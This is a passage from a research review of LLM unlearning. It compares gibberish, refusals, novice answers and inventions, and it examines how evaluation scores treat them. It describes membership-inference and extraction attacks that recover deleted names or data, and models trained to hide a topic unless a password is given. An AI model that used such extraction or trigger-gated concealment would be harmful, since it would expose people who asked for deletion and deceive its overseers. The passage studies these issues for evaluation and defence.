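*ForgetMark* (2026) describes how to use this signal as a hidden mark of ownership. The owner makes the model forget chosen question-answer pairs. To identify a copy, the owner asks it the same questions and checks whether the preset answers are unusually unlikely or missing from the replies.

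Loss-based attacks need the model's probabilities, which many chat services do not show. Whether the model writes gibberish matters much more when someone can see only its replies.

### Traces in answers about other subjects

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* whether an outsider could recognise an unlearned model without knowing what it had forgotten. They applied RMU and NPO to four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters to make them forget the hazardous topics in WMDP. They also measured how predictable replies were to GPT-2, an older language model. By this measure, Yi-34B's replies on the hazardous topics were clearly different after RMU, but its replies to unrelated questions looked much the same as before.

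The researchers then trained a small neural network to tell original models from unlearned ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. One version used the written replies, converted into lists of numbers. Another used the model's activations just before it computes token scores. The table shows the accuracy Chen and colleagues obtained from written replies after RMU. The unrelated prompts came from MMLU and from UltraChat, a collection of everyday requests.

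| Model and classifier training | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on WMDP and MMLU replies | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on WMDP replies only | 95% | 52% | 55% |
| Yi-34B, trained on WMDP and MMLU replies | 94% | 96% | 87% |

A classifier trained only on replies about hazardous topics performed close to chance on other subjects. It had presumably learned to recognise the odd replies about weapons, which do not occur elsewhere. A classifier trained on both kinds of reply could detect subtler differences.

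The two unlearning methods left different traces. After NPO, unlearning could be detected from Zephyr-7B's written replies with 99 to 100% accuracy on every kind of prompt, because NPO had changed the model's writing in general. After RMU, the same model's replies to MMLU questions gave only 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Detection from activations, however, was generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated prompts after RMU too. Chen and colleagues found a shift along the direction in which activations varied most. For NPO it appeared in the final layer, while for RMU on Yi-34B it appeared in an earlier layer that RMU had changed.

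Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The MMLU figures for RMU fit this only loosely: 54% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 79% for 8 billion, 77% for 14 billion and 96% for 34 billion. The four models also come from different families, so size may not be the cause. An outsider would need examples of original and unlearned models to train a classifier that detects unlearning, and the one trained on Llama transferred poorly to other models.

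Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, question what these classifiers detect. They used gradient ascent and two other methods to train models to hide a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the prompt contained a password. Classifiers could detect these models from short stories unrelated to the hidden topics. Accuracy was consistently above 95%, even though each classifier had trained only on other models and other topics. Models that were only instructed to hide a topic were much harder to detect. Their stories were also more varied, with an average of 314 different three-word sequences, compared with 228 for the trained models.

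The classifiers may therefore be recognising damaged writing. This would explain the results for NPO, but it is less convincing for Yi-34B after RMU, because that model's answers on unrelated subjects read normally. In either case, detecting that a model has gone through unlearning does not identify what it forgot. Chen and colleagues came closer to identifying the forgotten content by using statistics such as the entropy of the output to judge whether a given prompt belonged to the forget set. They were right more than 70% of the time.

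### From a suspicious model to a deleted name

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to identify the exact question that a model had forgotten. In *FUMA*, an earlier version of the paper, they used Llama-2 models that had each unlearned a single fact through gradient ascent combined with training on retained data. They checked that the models then gave a different but plausible answer. An attacker had to pick the forgotten question out of five, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

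| What the attacker used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| The written answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The loss on the question | 15 to 20% |
| The change in loss from the original model | 49.3% |
| Gradients, from the model's parameters | 99% |

When the answers stayed plausible, the attacker learned almost nothing from reading them. This is indirect evidence that gibberish exposes a deletion to ordinary users, though the researchers did not repeat the test on models that produced gibberish. They left out smaller models, such as Phi-1.5, because unlearning often made them incoherent.

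The 99% result depends on how the researchers did the unlearning. They trained small add-on layers and left the original parameters unchanged, and the attack compared gradients in the two. When the attack used only gradients from the original layers, it found the forgotten question 32.7% of the time. A developer who merged the add-on layers into the model before releasing it might therefore reveal less. The researchers expect the attack to work on fully retrained parameters too, but they did not test this.

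A model's written replies can be enough to reveal what was removed if they are unusual. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, searched for forgotten names in models that refused questions about them. Using only the model's replies and a set of questions about retained material, they identified the forgotten name every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. The forgotten names also appeared in the retained questions, so the search started from a list that included them. The researchers looked for refusals and did not test gibberish, but an attacker should find repeated words at least as easy to notice, since ordinary chatbots refuse questions for many other reasons.

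An attacker who has both the old and new versions of a model does not need incoherent output to find what was removed. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that comparing the two can expose which example was deleted. In tests on the language model GPT-Neo, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such comparisons worked better than membership inference on the original model alone. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructs deleted text from the two sets of parameters. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* extracts deleted data even after exact unlearning, which retrains the model without that data, when both versions expose their token scores. A company can withdraw the old version of a chatbot it runs itself, but not a model that people have already downloaded.

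### Who is harmed?

Disclosing what was removed would do the most harm to the person who asked for its deletion. Au and colleagues imagine a hospital's assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it answers normally about every other patient and treatment but refuses on that combination, the refusal discloses the link. Gibberish on that combination alone would disclose it too. In their other example, a legal assistant refuses to discuss one company's planned purchase of another, and the disclosure would harm the companies. Both cases are hypothetical. Experiments show that attackers can find forgotten names and questions, but the tests used invented people, public figures and artificial records. Nobody has measured what happens to a real person after a deletion request.

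The trace left by unlearning can also point to the wrong person. In an experiment by Ji and colleagues, a model lost Geoffrey Hinton's birth date along with Isaac Newton's. A user of that model might have concluded that Hinton had asked for his data to be deleted.

The removal of weapons knowledge need not be secret, but gibberish could still reveal the boundary of what was removed. Someone could vary a question about a virus until the fluent answers stopped, to learn which details the developer considered dangerous. Chen and colleagues' success in recognising forget-set prompts makes this plausible, but they did not try to locate the boundary or show that doing so would help an attacker. RMU also damages performance on introductory virology, so a gibberish response would be weak evidence that the real answer is dangerous.

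Chen and colleagues warn that recognising an unlearned model could help attackers choose which models to try to recover knowledge from. This adds little risk if the developer has already announced the unlearning. It is a bigger concern when the developer wants to keep the unlearning secret, and Deepak and colleagues point out that traces of unlearning can reveal a company's internal policies.

Detectability can also help the person who asked for deletion. A company may falsely claim to have removed someone's data, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training records. The attacks in *FUMA* could let an auditor check whether a model has unlearned a particular item, although the most accurate one requires access to the model's parameters.

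## Is a refusal or a novice's answer better than gibberish?

For most honest users, a refusal or a novice's answer is better than gibberish, because they can read it and may realize from it that they should look elsewhere. Neither is better evidence than gibberish that the knowledge is gone, and a confident made-up answer can do more harm than gibberish. Even so, several researchers who work on hazardous knowledge have adopted the coherence standard, which the original WMDP evaluation did not apply to answers about hazardous topics. One of them, Samuel Marks, is an author of both the WMDP paper and a later method meant to keep such answers readable.

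### ELM aims for a novice's answer

That method is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, judge it by three main criteria. Innocence means the model no longer has the target knowledge, specificity means it keeps its other abilities, and seamlessness means it still writes fluently when asked about the erased subject. In their view, gradient-based methods fail on specificity and RMU fails on seamlessness.

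Gradient ascent leaves open what should replace the old text. ELM trains the model towards a definite replacement, which Gandikota and colleagues derive from the original model. They place a short phrase before a text about bioweapons, presenting its author either as an expert or as a novice who knows nothing about the subject. The words that become more likely after the expert phrase are the ones the model associates with expertise. Write $c_-$ for the expert phrase and $c_+$ for the novice phrase. The target probability of the next token $x_t$, given the text so far, is

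$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *P* is the original model and η sets how strongly to favour the novice. In the invented example below, three tokens could follow "The virus attaches to", and η is 1.

| Next token | Original model | After the expert phrase | After the novice phrase | Target |
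|---|---|---|---|---|
| "receptors" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| "cells" | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| "lamp" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The technical word loses most of its probability to the everyday one. "Lamp" stays unlikely, because neither phrase favours it.

The formula can still go wrong because it uses the ratio of two probabilities, regardless of how small they are. If a word has a probability of 0.1% after the expert phrase and 1% after the novice phrase, the formula multiplies its probability by ten before rescaling, even though a novice would rarely write it. With η at 3, the factor is 1,000. Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM's answers are sometimes fluent but don't make sense, and suggest that the change in probabilities may be too strong.

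ELM's training loss adds up three terms, each with its own weight:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fluency}}$$

The erasing term pulls the model's predictions on hazardous documents towards the target. The retaining term keeps its predictions on other documents close to those of the original model. For the fluency term, Gandikota and colleagues use the target probabilities to generate new continuations of hazardous prompts, then train the model on them. The erasing term only trains the model's predictions within real documents, but when the model answers a question, it has to continue from its own output, which may look nothing like those documents. This is probably why small models need the fluency term.

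### Forgetting without fluency

Gandikota and colleagues measure seamlessness by giving a model WMDP questions without answer options and letting it generate up to 500 tokens. They then use another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to compute a score called reverse perplexity, which is *e* raised to Llama's average loss per token on those answers. A score of 11 means that, on average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 11 equally likely ones. Lower scores are supposed to indicate more fluent text.

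The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, including versions of ELM trained without one of its terms. Figures are percentages except in the last two columns.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
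| ELM without the fluency term | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| ELM without the retaining term | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| ELM without the erasing term | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

The model still forgets the content when the fluency term is removed. It even forgets slightly more by WMDP accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at that measure would choose the version that writes gibberish. That version produced no words at all when asked how a difference between two families of viruses affects vaccine development. Forgetting and readable writing are therefore separate, at least in a model of this size, and a developer who wants both has to train for both.

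Models can also forget without producing gibberish. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, stayed fluent after ELM even without its fluency term. Llama3-70B's reverse perplexity was 4.3 without the term and 4.8 with it, and its biology accuracy fell from 82.4% to about 32–34% either way. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models can identify more precisely which text belongs to the unwanted subject.

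The full version of ELM answered the vaccine question with "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", followed by a warning that the matter was too dangerous to pursue. The reply is readable and wouldn't help an attacker, but the claim is made up, the warning is unnecessary, and a student would learn nothing true from it. A real novice might have said "I don't know what genome polarity is".

An answer can score well on reverse perplexity because it is predictable, even if it makes no sense. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced both the erasing target and the fluency text with random material, the model answered the same question by repeating "crefactor" with rising numbers. That version scored 9.5, slightly better than the complete method. RMU also had better reverse perplexity than ELM on the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The RMU versions had forgotten much less, still answering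 at least 46% of the biology questions correctly, so their answers may have stayed closer to normal.

Fluent output doesn't show that a model has forgotten the content. Gandikota and colleagues tested an existing model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. It wrote as fluently as the original Llama-2 and still answered 58.6% of multiple-choice questions about the books correctly, compared with 66.4% before unlearning. A model trained with their own method, ELM, answered 38.3% correctly and had the same fluency score.

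### CRISP counts fluency in the final score

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) go further in *CRISP* and make readable writing part of the overall result. They object to RMU's incoherent answers and to ELM's abrupt changes of subject, which can follow even harmless questions.

CRISP uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word. Many features correspond to recognisable topics. CRISP finds the features that are much more active on hazardous text than on related harmless text, and trains the model to suppress them. The training also keeps the model's final-layer activations close to their original values on a few sentences about biosecurity or cybersecurity, so that the model can still write coherently about subjects close to the removed topic.

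To test the writing, Ashuach and colleagues used 100 prompts in each field. Some concerned general ideas such as "genetics" and others concerned target topics such as "infection". Claude Sonnet 4, a language model acting as judge, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency and the same for how well it dealt with the concept in the prompt. The overall score is

$$\text{Overall} = \mathrm{HM}(100-U,\ R,\ M,\ 50F,\ 50C)$$

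where HM is the harmonic mean, *U* is accuracy on the WMDP questions, *R* is accuracy on harmless questions in the same field, and *M* is accuracy on MMLU. *F* and *C* are the fluency and concept scores. As in TOFU's model utility, one low part pulls down the whole score, so a method cannot make up for unreadable answers by forgetting more.

The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Biology: fluency | Biology: concept | Biology: overall | Cybersecurity: fluency | Cybersecurity: concept | Cybersecurity: overall |
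|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.24 | 1.77 | 56.6 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 0.56 | 1.58 | 52.5 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 52.5 |
| ELM | 0.25 | 1.24 | 33.9 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 0.77 | 1.58 | 60.1 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 61.7 |

RMU roughly halves the model's fluency in both fields, and its overall score falls below that of the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The two writing scores account for this. Without them, the harmonic mean of the other three parts in biology would be 64.0 for RMU and 49.3 for the original. Whether RMU improved the model therefore depends on whether readability is part of the score.

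CRISP does best overall on this model, but it loses more than a third of the original fluency in biology. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, CRISP's overall cybersecurity score is 49.0, below the original model's 52.6. A developer would be unlikely to conclude from this that the hazardous knowledge should stay in. The overall score weights its five parts equally, and someone worried about attacks would probably give more weight to forgetting.

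The judge also rated RMU more fluent than ELM in biology, reversing ELM's advantage. The gap was even larger on Gemma-2-2B, where ELM scored 0.14 and RMU scored 0.76. In cybersecurity, ELM scored higher on both models. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures of fluency, and each team chose the settings for its competitor's method, so it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. A claim that a method produces coherent output should name the subject and the test.

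### Steering towards a meaningful concept

RMU pushes activations towards a random direction, which almost never coincides with anything meaningful. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, a team that includes researchers who had earlier analysed RMU's randomness, prove this for any fixed concept direction $v$ and random direction *u*, both of length 1:

$$P\big(|u \cdot v| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

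Here *d* is the number of activations per token and ε is the largest overlap considered negligible. For Zephyr-7B, *d* is 4,096, so the chance that a random direction overlaps with a given concept by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than 3 in a billion.

They therefore try directions with a meaning. To find one for truthfulness, they collect activations for true and false answers to the same questions and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights give the direction. During unlearning, they add this direction to the original activations for hazardous text, minimising

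$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathrm{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - (h_0(x) + c\,v)\rVert^2$$

along with a retain loss like RMU's. As before, $h_0$ is the original model's activation, $h$ is the new one and *c* is the size of the push.

On Zephyr-7B, steering towards truthfulness lowered average WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as steering in a random direction did. Dang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B compare pairs of answers and pick the more grammatically correct one, disregarding factual accuracy. Models steered towards a concept often wrote more coherently on WMDP questions than those steered at random or unlearned with other methods, but they wrote worse on MMLU questions. The researchers suspect that the concept directions overlap with subjects the model was meant to keep, so steering along them also disturbs ordinary answers.

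When the chosen concept is refusal, the disturbance can spread far beyond the forgotten content. Llama-3-8B refused 3.8% of a set of harmless requests before unlearning, all of them after unlearning with a refusal direction, and only 4.8% after unlearning with a random direction. The MMLU score hardly changed, falling from 63.8% to 62.5%. In this case, a random direction would serve honest users much better because the model would fail on one subject but still help with the rest.

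Using a meaningful direction did not remove the knowledge more thoroughly than using a random one. Dang and colleagues took the unlearned Zephyr models and cancelled the direction in which unlearning had moved their activations. Biology accuracy returned to between 62.5% and 63.8%, whether the direction had been random, truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The original model scored 63.9%. The procedure requires the original model, and an attacker who had that model would not need the procedure. But the result suggests that all four versions still held the knowledge, even though their answers were very different, and the researchers concede that their method may not be true erasure.

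### Refusals that last one question

*Unlearners Can Lie* holds that a model should admit ignorance of forgotten material, and it defines which replies count as dishonest. A model fails if it confidently reproduces the knowledge or invents a substitute, or if it says it does not know but abandons that answer when someone rephrases or repeats the question. The paper also counts repeated rare tokens as dishonest, because the model does not acknowledge its limits. But "lamp lamp lamp" makes no claim that could be false, so it is better described as a failure to inform.

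The paper's method, ReVa, starts with a model that has already gone through RMU. Its designers took 20 questions the model had declined to answer and found the direction its activations shared on them. They then trained the model again to pull its activations for hazardous text towards that direction. The table gives the share of WMDP biology questions each version declined when first asked, and the share it also declined when asked again. BLUR is another method that scrambles internal representations.

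| Version | Declined once | Declined both times | First refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then training to answer "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

RMU alone almost never makes a model answer "I don't know". Training the model to do so produces many refusals, but most disappear after one mild follow-up. Refusals from ReVa last longer, though about two-fifths of the questions still get some other reply at first. ReVa did not cause the kind of general refusal that Dang and colleagues saw. On common-sense questions, the model agreed with its own earlier answers 91% of the time, compared with 88% before unlearning.

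A model that refuses consistently may have learned to refuse without losing the knowledge. When the researchers trained an ordinary model to answer "I don't know" without RMU, it refused often but still did well on the multiple-choice questions, so it had kept much of the knowledge. ReVa's refusals also depended on the question format. The RMU model with ReVa declined 61% of written questions, but when a multiple-choice test included "I don't know", it chose that option only 7% of the time.

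Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose "I don't know" very often when it was always option E, but only because they favored the letter E. They chose E about as often when the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers randomized the order of the options, a model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather remark 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

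Rephrasing a question can also undo a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that unlearning should end in a refusal suited to the question, because a chatbot trained to follow instructions usually admits ignorance of things it has never seen. They trained Llama-2 to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer on 40 factual questions. Word overlap with the true answers was 0.36 on the original questions and rose to 0.52 on rephrased ones. AlphaEdit, a method designed to change single facts in a model, did better, with overlaps of 0.08 and 0.14, but one of its replies to "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?" was "204 years ago."

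They also asked 20 people to rate the replies for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. An editing method called WISE rated best, scoring about 3.2 after training on stock refusals and 2.9 after training on refusals tailored to each question. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data scored 1.55. People rated clear refusals higher, but even the best method scored around the middle of the scale.

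### What each reply does to four people

The table compares how each possible reply affects four people. A "novice's answer" is general knowledge with its gaps acknowledged, and an "invention" is false detail stated confidently.

| Reply | Malicious user | Honest user in the same field | Person whose data was deleted | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets nothing at first, but learns where to push | Knows to look elsewhere | Exposed if the model refuses only about them | Can't tell lost knowledge from withheld knowledge |
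| Novice's answer | Gets only general knowledge | Gets some help | Looks like any other unknown person | Can compare it with a model that never learned the subject, if there is one |
| Invention | Gets false instructions | May believe it | May suffer from false claims | Has to check the facts |
| Gibberish | Gets nothing usable | Gets no help or explanation | Faces no false claims, but stands out | Can't tell lost knowledge from blocked knowledge |

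If the knowledge is gone from the model, neither a refusal nor gibberish helps a malicious user. If it is still there, a refusal shows the user which topic to try again in other words, and gibberish does much the same. A made-up answer might waste the user's time, but it might also cause an accident or be close enough to the truth for someone with some training to correct it.

A novice's answer helps an honest user most. A nursing student who asks about a virus could still get an explanation of infection in general and a warning that the model lacks the details. ELM's goal is closest to this, although its sample reply about vaccines falls short. A refusal is next best, provided the model refuses only when it should. A student who receives repeated words may think the service is broken and ask again.

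The wording of a refusal matters most to the person whose data was deleted. "I can't discuss Oda Ferrant" reveals that the name is restricted. A model can avoid this by saying "I don't know of a novelist called Oda Ferrant", provided that it says the same about any obscure name. Au and colleagues recovered forgotten names from refusals because those refusals appeared only for those names. This approach doesn't work for famous people. Everyone expects a chatbot to know about Jane Austen, so claiming not to know her would be as conspicuous as gibberish.

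An auditor learns little from a refusal, a novice's answer or gibberish alone. Even a convincing novice's answer may come from a model that still has the expertise. Gandikota and colleagues produce ELM's own target this way, by asking a knowledgeable model to write as a novice. They support their claim of erasure with linear probes that found almost nothing in ELM's activations, but RMU had passed the same limited test.

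### When gibberish is better than invention

Gibberish is easiest to defend when the alternative is a confident fabrication. *Unlearners Can Lie* gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. After unlearning, an RMU model produced a made-up description of the drug, while an NPO model repeated abnormal tokens. A patient who finds an old packet might act on the made-up description, but could not act on the repeated tokens and would have to ask a pharmacist. *BLADE* defends its non-linguistic output for the same reason.

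The paper describes invented answers as more misleading than an admission of uncertainty. That favours a refusal over an invented answer, but it doesn't settle whether gibberish is also better than invention. For a medical or legal question, where a person may act on the answer, gibberish seems clearly safer than a wrong guess. For a question about a novel's plot, a wrong guess would do little damage, and a user might prefer it to gibberish.

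An invented answer can also reveal the person or fact that unlearning was meant to hide. In *Editing as Unlearning*, a model that had gone through gradient ascent with retained data answered the question about "Pride and Prejudice" with a fluent sentence that named the author, Jane Austen, but put her birth in 1752, 23 years too early. A similar answer about a private person who wanted to be forgotten would expose their name and add a falsehood. An invented crime or illness could also be defamatory.

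Developers can also filter out gibberish more easily than made-up answers. A simple program can detect many repeated words or blank lines before the user sees them and substitute a notice that the model can't answer. To catch a made-up answer, the program would need the true one, which is the information the developer set out to remove.

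## Do current scores notice when the answers are gibberish?

Most common scores don't penalize gibberish, and some even reward it, because few depend on whether a model's replies make sense. For example, suppose a developer makes a model forget the novelist Oda Ferrant, and the model now answers every question about her with blank lines but answers questions on every other subject exactly as before.

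### A model that answers with blank lines

Two quite different models could show a user these same blank lines. In a "blocked" model, unlearning has changed only the start of the answer. The model will almost certainly begin with a line break, but if someone supplies the first word of the old answer, it completes the rest. In a "scrambled" model, a line break is the most likely token at every point in any text about Ferrant.

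| Score | What the evaluator measures | Effect of the blank lines |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Which of four letters is most likely | Misses them |
| Truth ratio and TOFU's forget quality | Probabilities of true and false answers written in advance | Misses them |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Words that the reply shares with the old answer | Rewards them |
| MUSE's memorization scores | Word overlap on news articles and books | Rewards them |
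| Membership inference | Loss on the forgotten text | Misses them, but penalises the very high loss of a scrambled model |
| Model utility and MMLU | Performance on other subjects | Misses them |
| Gibberish classifier | Whether the reply looks like normal text | Should penalise them |
| Judge model | Whatever the evaluator asks about the reply | Rewards them for secrecy, penalises them for coherence |

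Multiple-choice accuracy and the truth ratio don't detect when a model outputs blank lines, because neither requires the model to write anything. The evaluator supplies the possible answers and measures the probability the model assigns to each one.

The truth ratio compares the probabilities of false answers with that of a true one. Suppose that, before unlearning, the model gave the true answer about Ferrant's mother an average probability of 0.5 per token and the false ones 0.15, for a ratio of 0.3. All the answers are ten tokens long and begin with "Oda". In the blocked model, "Oda" is 1,000 times less likely as a first token. The per-token average is the tenth root of the whole answer's probability, so it only halves, to about 0.25 for the true answer and 0.075 for the false ones. The ratio is still 0.3, so by TOFU's test the model would have forgotten nothing. That is correct about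 the stored knowledge, but the blank lines did not affect the result.

In the scrambled model, the ratio depends on the tiny probabilities that remain. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports a score of 0.00 for the repeated "always". This score is 1 minus TOFU's ratio, with negative results replaced by zero, so 0.00 means the false answers were at least as likely as the true one. The paper counts this as a sign of effective unlearning.

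Two other scores can separate the blocked model from the scrambled one. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework that combines the methods and tests of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, includes both. For exact memorization, an evaluator gives the model the true answer up to each point and counts how often its most likely next token is correct. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest. On a ten-token answer, the blocked model would score about 0.9 on both, because only the first token is wrong. The scrambled model would score close to 0. These scores reveal hidden knowledge, but a fluent model that had truly forgotten Ferrant would also score low, so they can't distinguish that model from one that writes nothing.

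Word overlap does use the model's own reply. Blank lines share no words with the old answer, so they score 0, the best possible result. Some combined scores make this worse. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, calculate what they call forget quality as

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \mathrm{HM}(\text{word overlap},\ \text{probability of the old answer})$$

where HM is the harmonic mean. (TOFU uses the same name for a statistical comparison with the retrained reference.) The zero for word overlap makes the harmonic mean zero too, so the blocked model would get a perfect 1.00 for its blank lines, even if it still gave the old answer an average probability of 0.45 per token.

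On MUSE, the blank-line model would get the best possible scores for forgetting. The table shows the scores it would get alongside Cong and colleagues' results on the news articles. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Questions on retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
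| Retrained reference | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 |
| Blank lines (hypothetical) | 0 | 0 | 55.5 |

Cong and colleagues call the verbatim score of their own method, EASE, the lowest "non-degenerate" one. This excludes gradient ascent, which did better on forgetting but could no longer answer anything, as they could tell from the zero in the last column. The blank-line model has no such zero, so someone would have to read its replies, not just these three columns, to exclude it.

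### Perplexity and fluency

Researchers often measure fluency with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. The term can refer to two different measurements. An evaluator can measure how poorly the unlearned model predicts the forgotten text, but somebody else wrote that text, so the result doesn't measure the model's own writing. To assess that writing, the evaluator can measure how poorly another model predicts the unlearned model's replies, as the ELM paper does with reverse perplexity.

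*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the first kind as a "fluency check". TRIAGE is a set of measurements of how widely an unlearning method has changed a model. It compares the model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forgotten material, related material that the model should keep, and general encyclopedia text. The fluency check divides the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before. A ratio near 1 on the last two kinds of text suggests that the model has stayed fluent there. Ataee and Triantafillou regard a rise on the forgotten material as compatible with successful unlearning, which is reasonable, since a retrained reference would also have higher perplexity on that material.

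The size of the rise in perplexity matters, though. After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on hazardous text and 100-fold on related text, and stayed about the same on general text. If the original perplexity on hazardous text was 10, the new one would be about 100,000, close to that of a model that chose evenly among all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens. Somebody who knew nothing about viruses could still predict that "the" is more likely than "lamp" after "the structure of". Ignorance alone therefore wouldn't explain a rise this large, which suggests that the model no longer processes hazardous text as English.

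Even so, the ratio doesn't establish what the model writes. The MUSE model that NPO had over-unlearned assigned the forgotten articles extremely low probability, yet it still answered many questions about them. The blocked model has the opposite problem. If the first token of a 200-token answer about Ferrant becomes 1,000 times less likely, the total loss rises by 6.9, or 0.035 per token, and perplexity rises by only about 3.5%. The result of a membership inference attack based on average loss would hardly change either, so neither measurement would reveal that every reply was blank.

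The second kind of perplexity could also be misleading. A long run of line breaks is easy to predict, so another model would probably give it a low perplexity, which is supposed to indicate fluent writing. The repeated "crefactor" in the ELM experiments scored well for the same reason.

TRIAGE's main measurement estimates how sensitive the loss on a text is to each of the model's parameters, and calculates how much unlearning has changed that pattern. It does not use perplexity. For RMU, the change was 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on related text and 0.2% on general text. TRIAGE therefore labels this model "partially localized", meaning that the change was greatest on the target text. But the gap between hazardous and related text is only 1.1 points, and the uncertainty on the related-text figure is 1.2 points. The label also does not reflect the hundredfold rise in perplexity on related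 text, which is more worrying for a student who asks an innocent question about biology.

### Gibberish classifiers

Dorna and colleagues measure the replies directly. Their framework includes a score called forget fluency, which comes from a small classifier trained to recognise gibberish. The classifier estimates how likely it is that a reply to a forget-set prompt is normal text. They first divide this score and TOFU's model utility by the values for the original model, then combine them:

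$$\text{utility} = \mathrm{HM}(\text{model utility},\ \text{forget fluency})$$

This is one of the few published scores that would penalize the blank-line model. Its model utility is 1, since nothing else has changed. If its forget fluency is 0.05, the combined utility is only about 0.10. If it also scores 0.97 for forgetting, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility is 0.17, compared with 0.98 without the fluency score.

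The penalty is much milder for a model that is incoherent only some of the time. A forget fluency of 0.5 gives a utility of 0.67 and an overall score of 0.79. That would still be higher than AltPO's score of 0.76, which Dorna and colleagues calculated by combining forgetting and utility in the same way. AltPO, which trains a model to give plausible alternative answers, kept 95% of the original utility but forgot less.

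Combining the two measurements also makes it harder to tell why a score is low. RMU had the lowest utility of the eight methods, 0.61. Its model may have written gibberish about the forgotten authors, lost ability elsewhere, or both. Readers can infer only that neither measurement was below 0.44. They need the separate fluency score to know whether the model writes sensibly about the forgotten authors.

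Researchers use scores to choose a method's settings, so a score also affects which models they publish. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) shows how this can favour gibberish. Its method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten material away from those of retained material. Tang and Khanna added this term to SimNPO, the simplified version of NPO, and varied the term's strength. For each setting, they generated answers to all 400 questions about 20 of TOFU's authors and ran the same gibberish classifier on the answers.

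| Strength of the added term | Overall unlearning score | Probability of normal text | Distinct tokens | Share of the commonest four-token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.868 | 93% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 86% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 61% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 38% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 28% | 62% |

The overall score is highest at a strength of 1.0, Tang and Khanna's default, where a single four-token sequence makes up almost half of a typical reply. They found that repeated runs at this strength differed by about 0.005, so its lead over a strength of 0.5 could easily be chance. Its lead over 0.3 is probably real, but it is only 0.019 and comes with a large loss of readable text. The model refused no questions at any strength.

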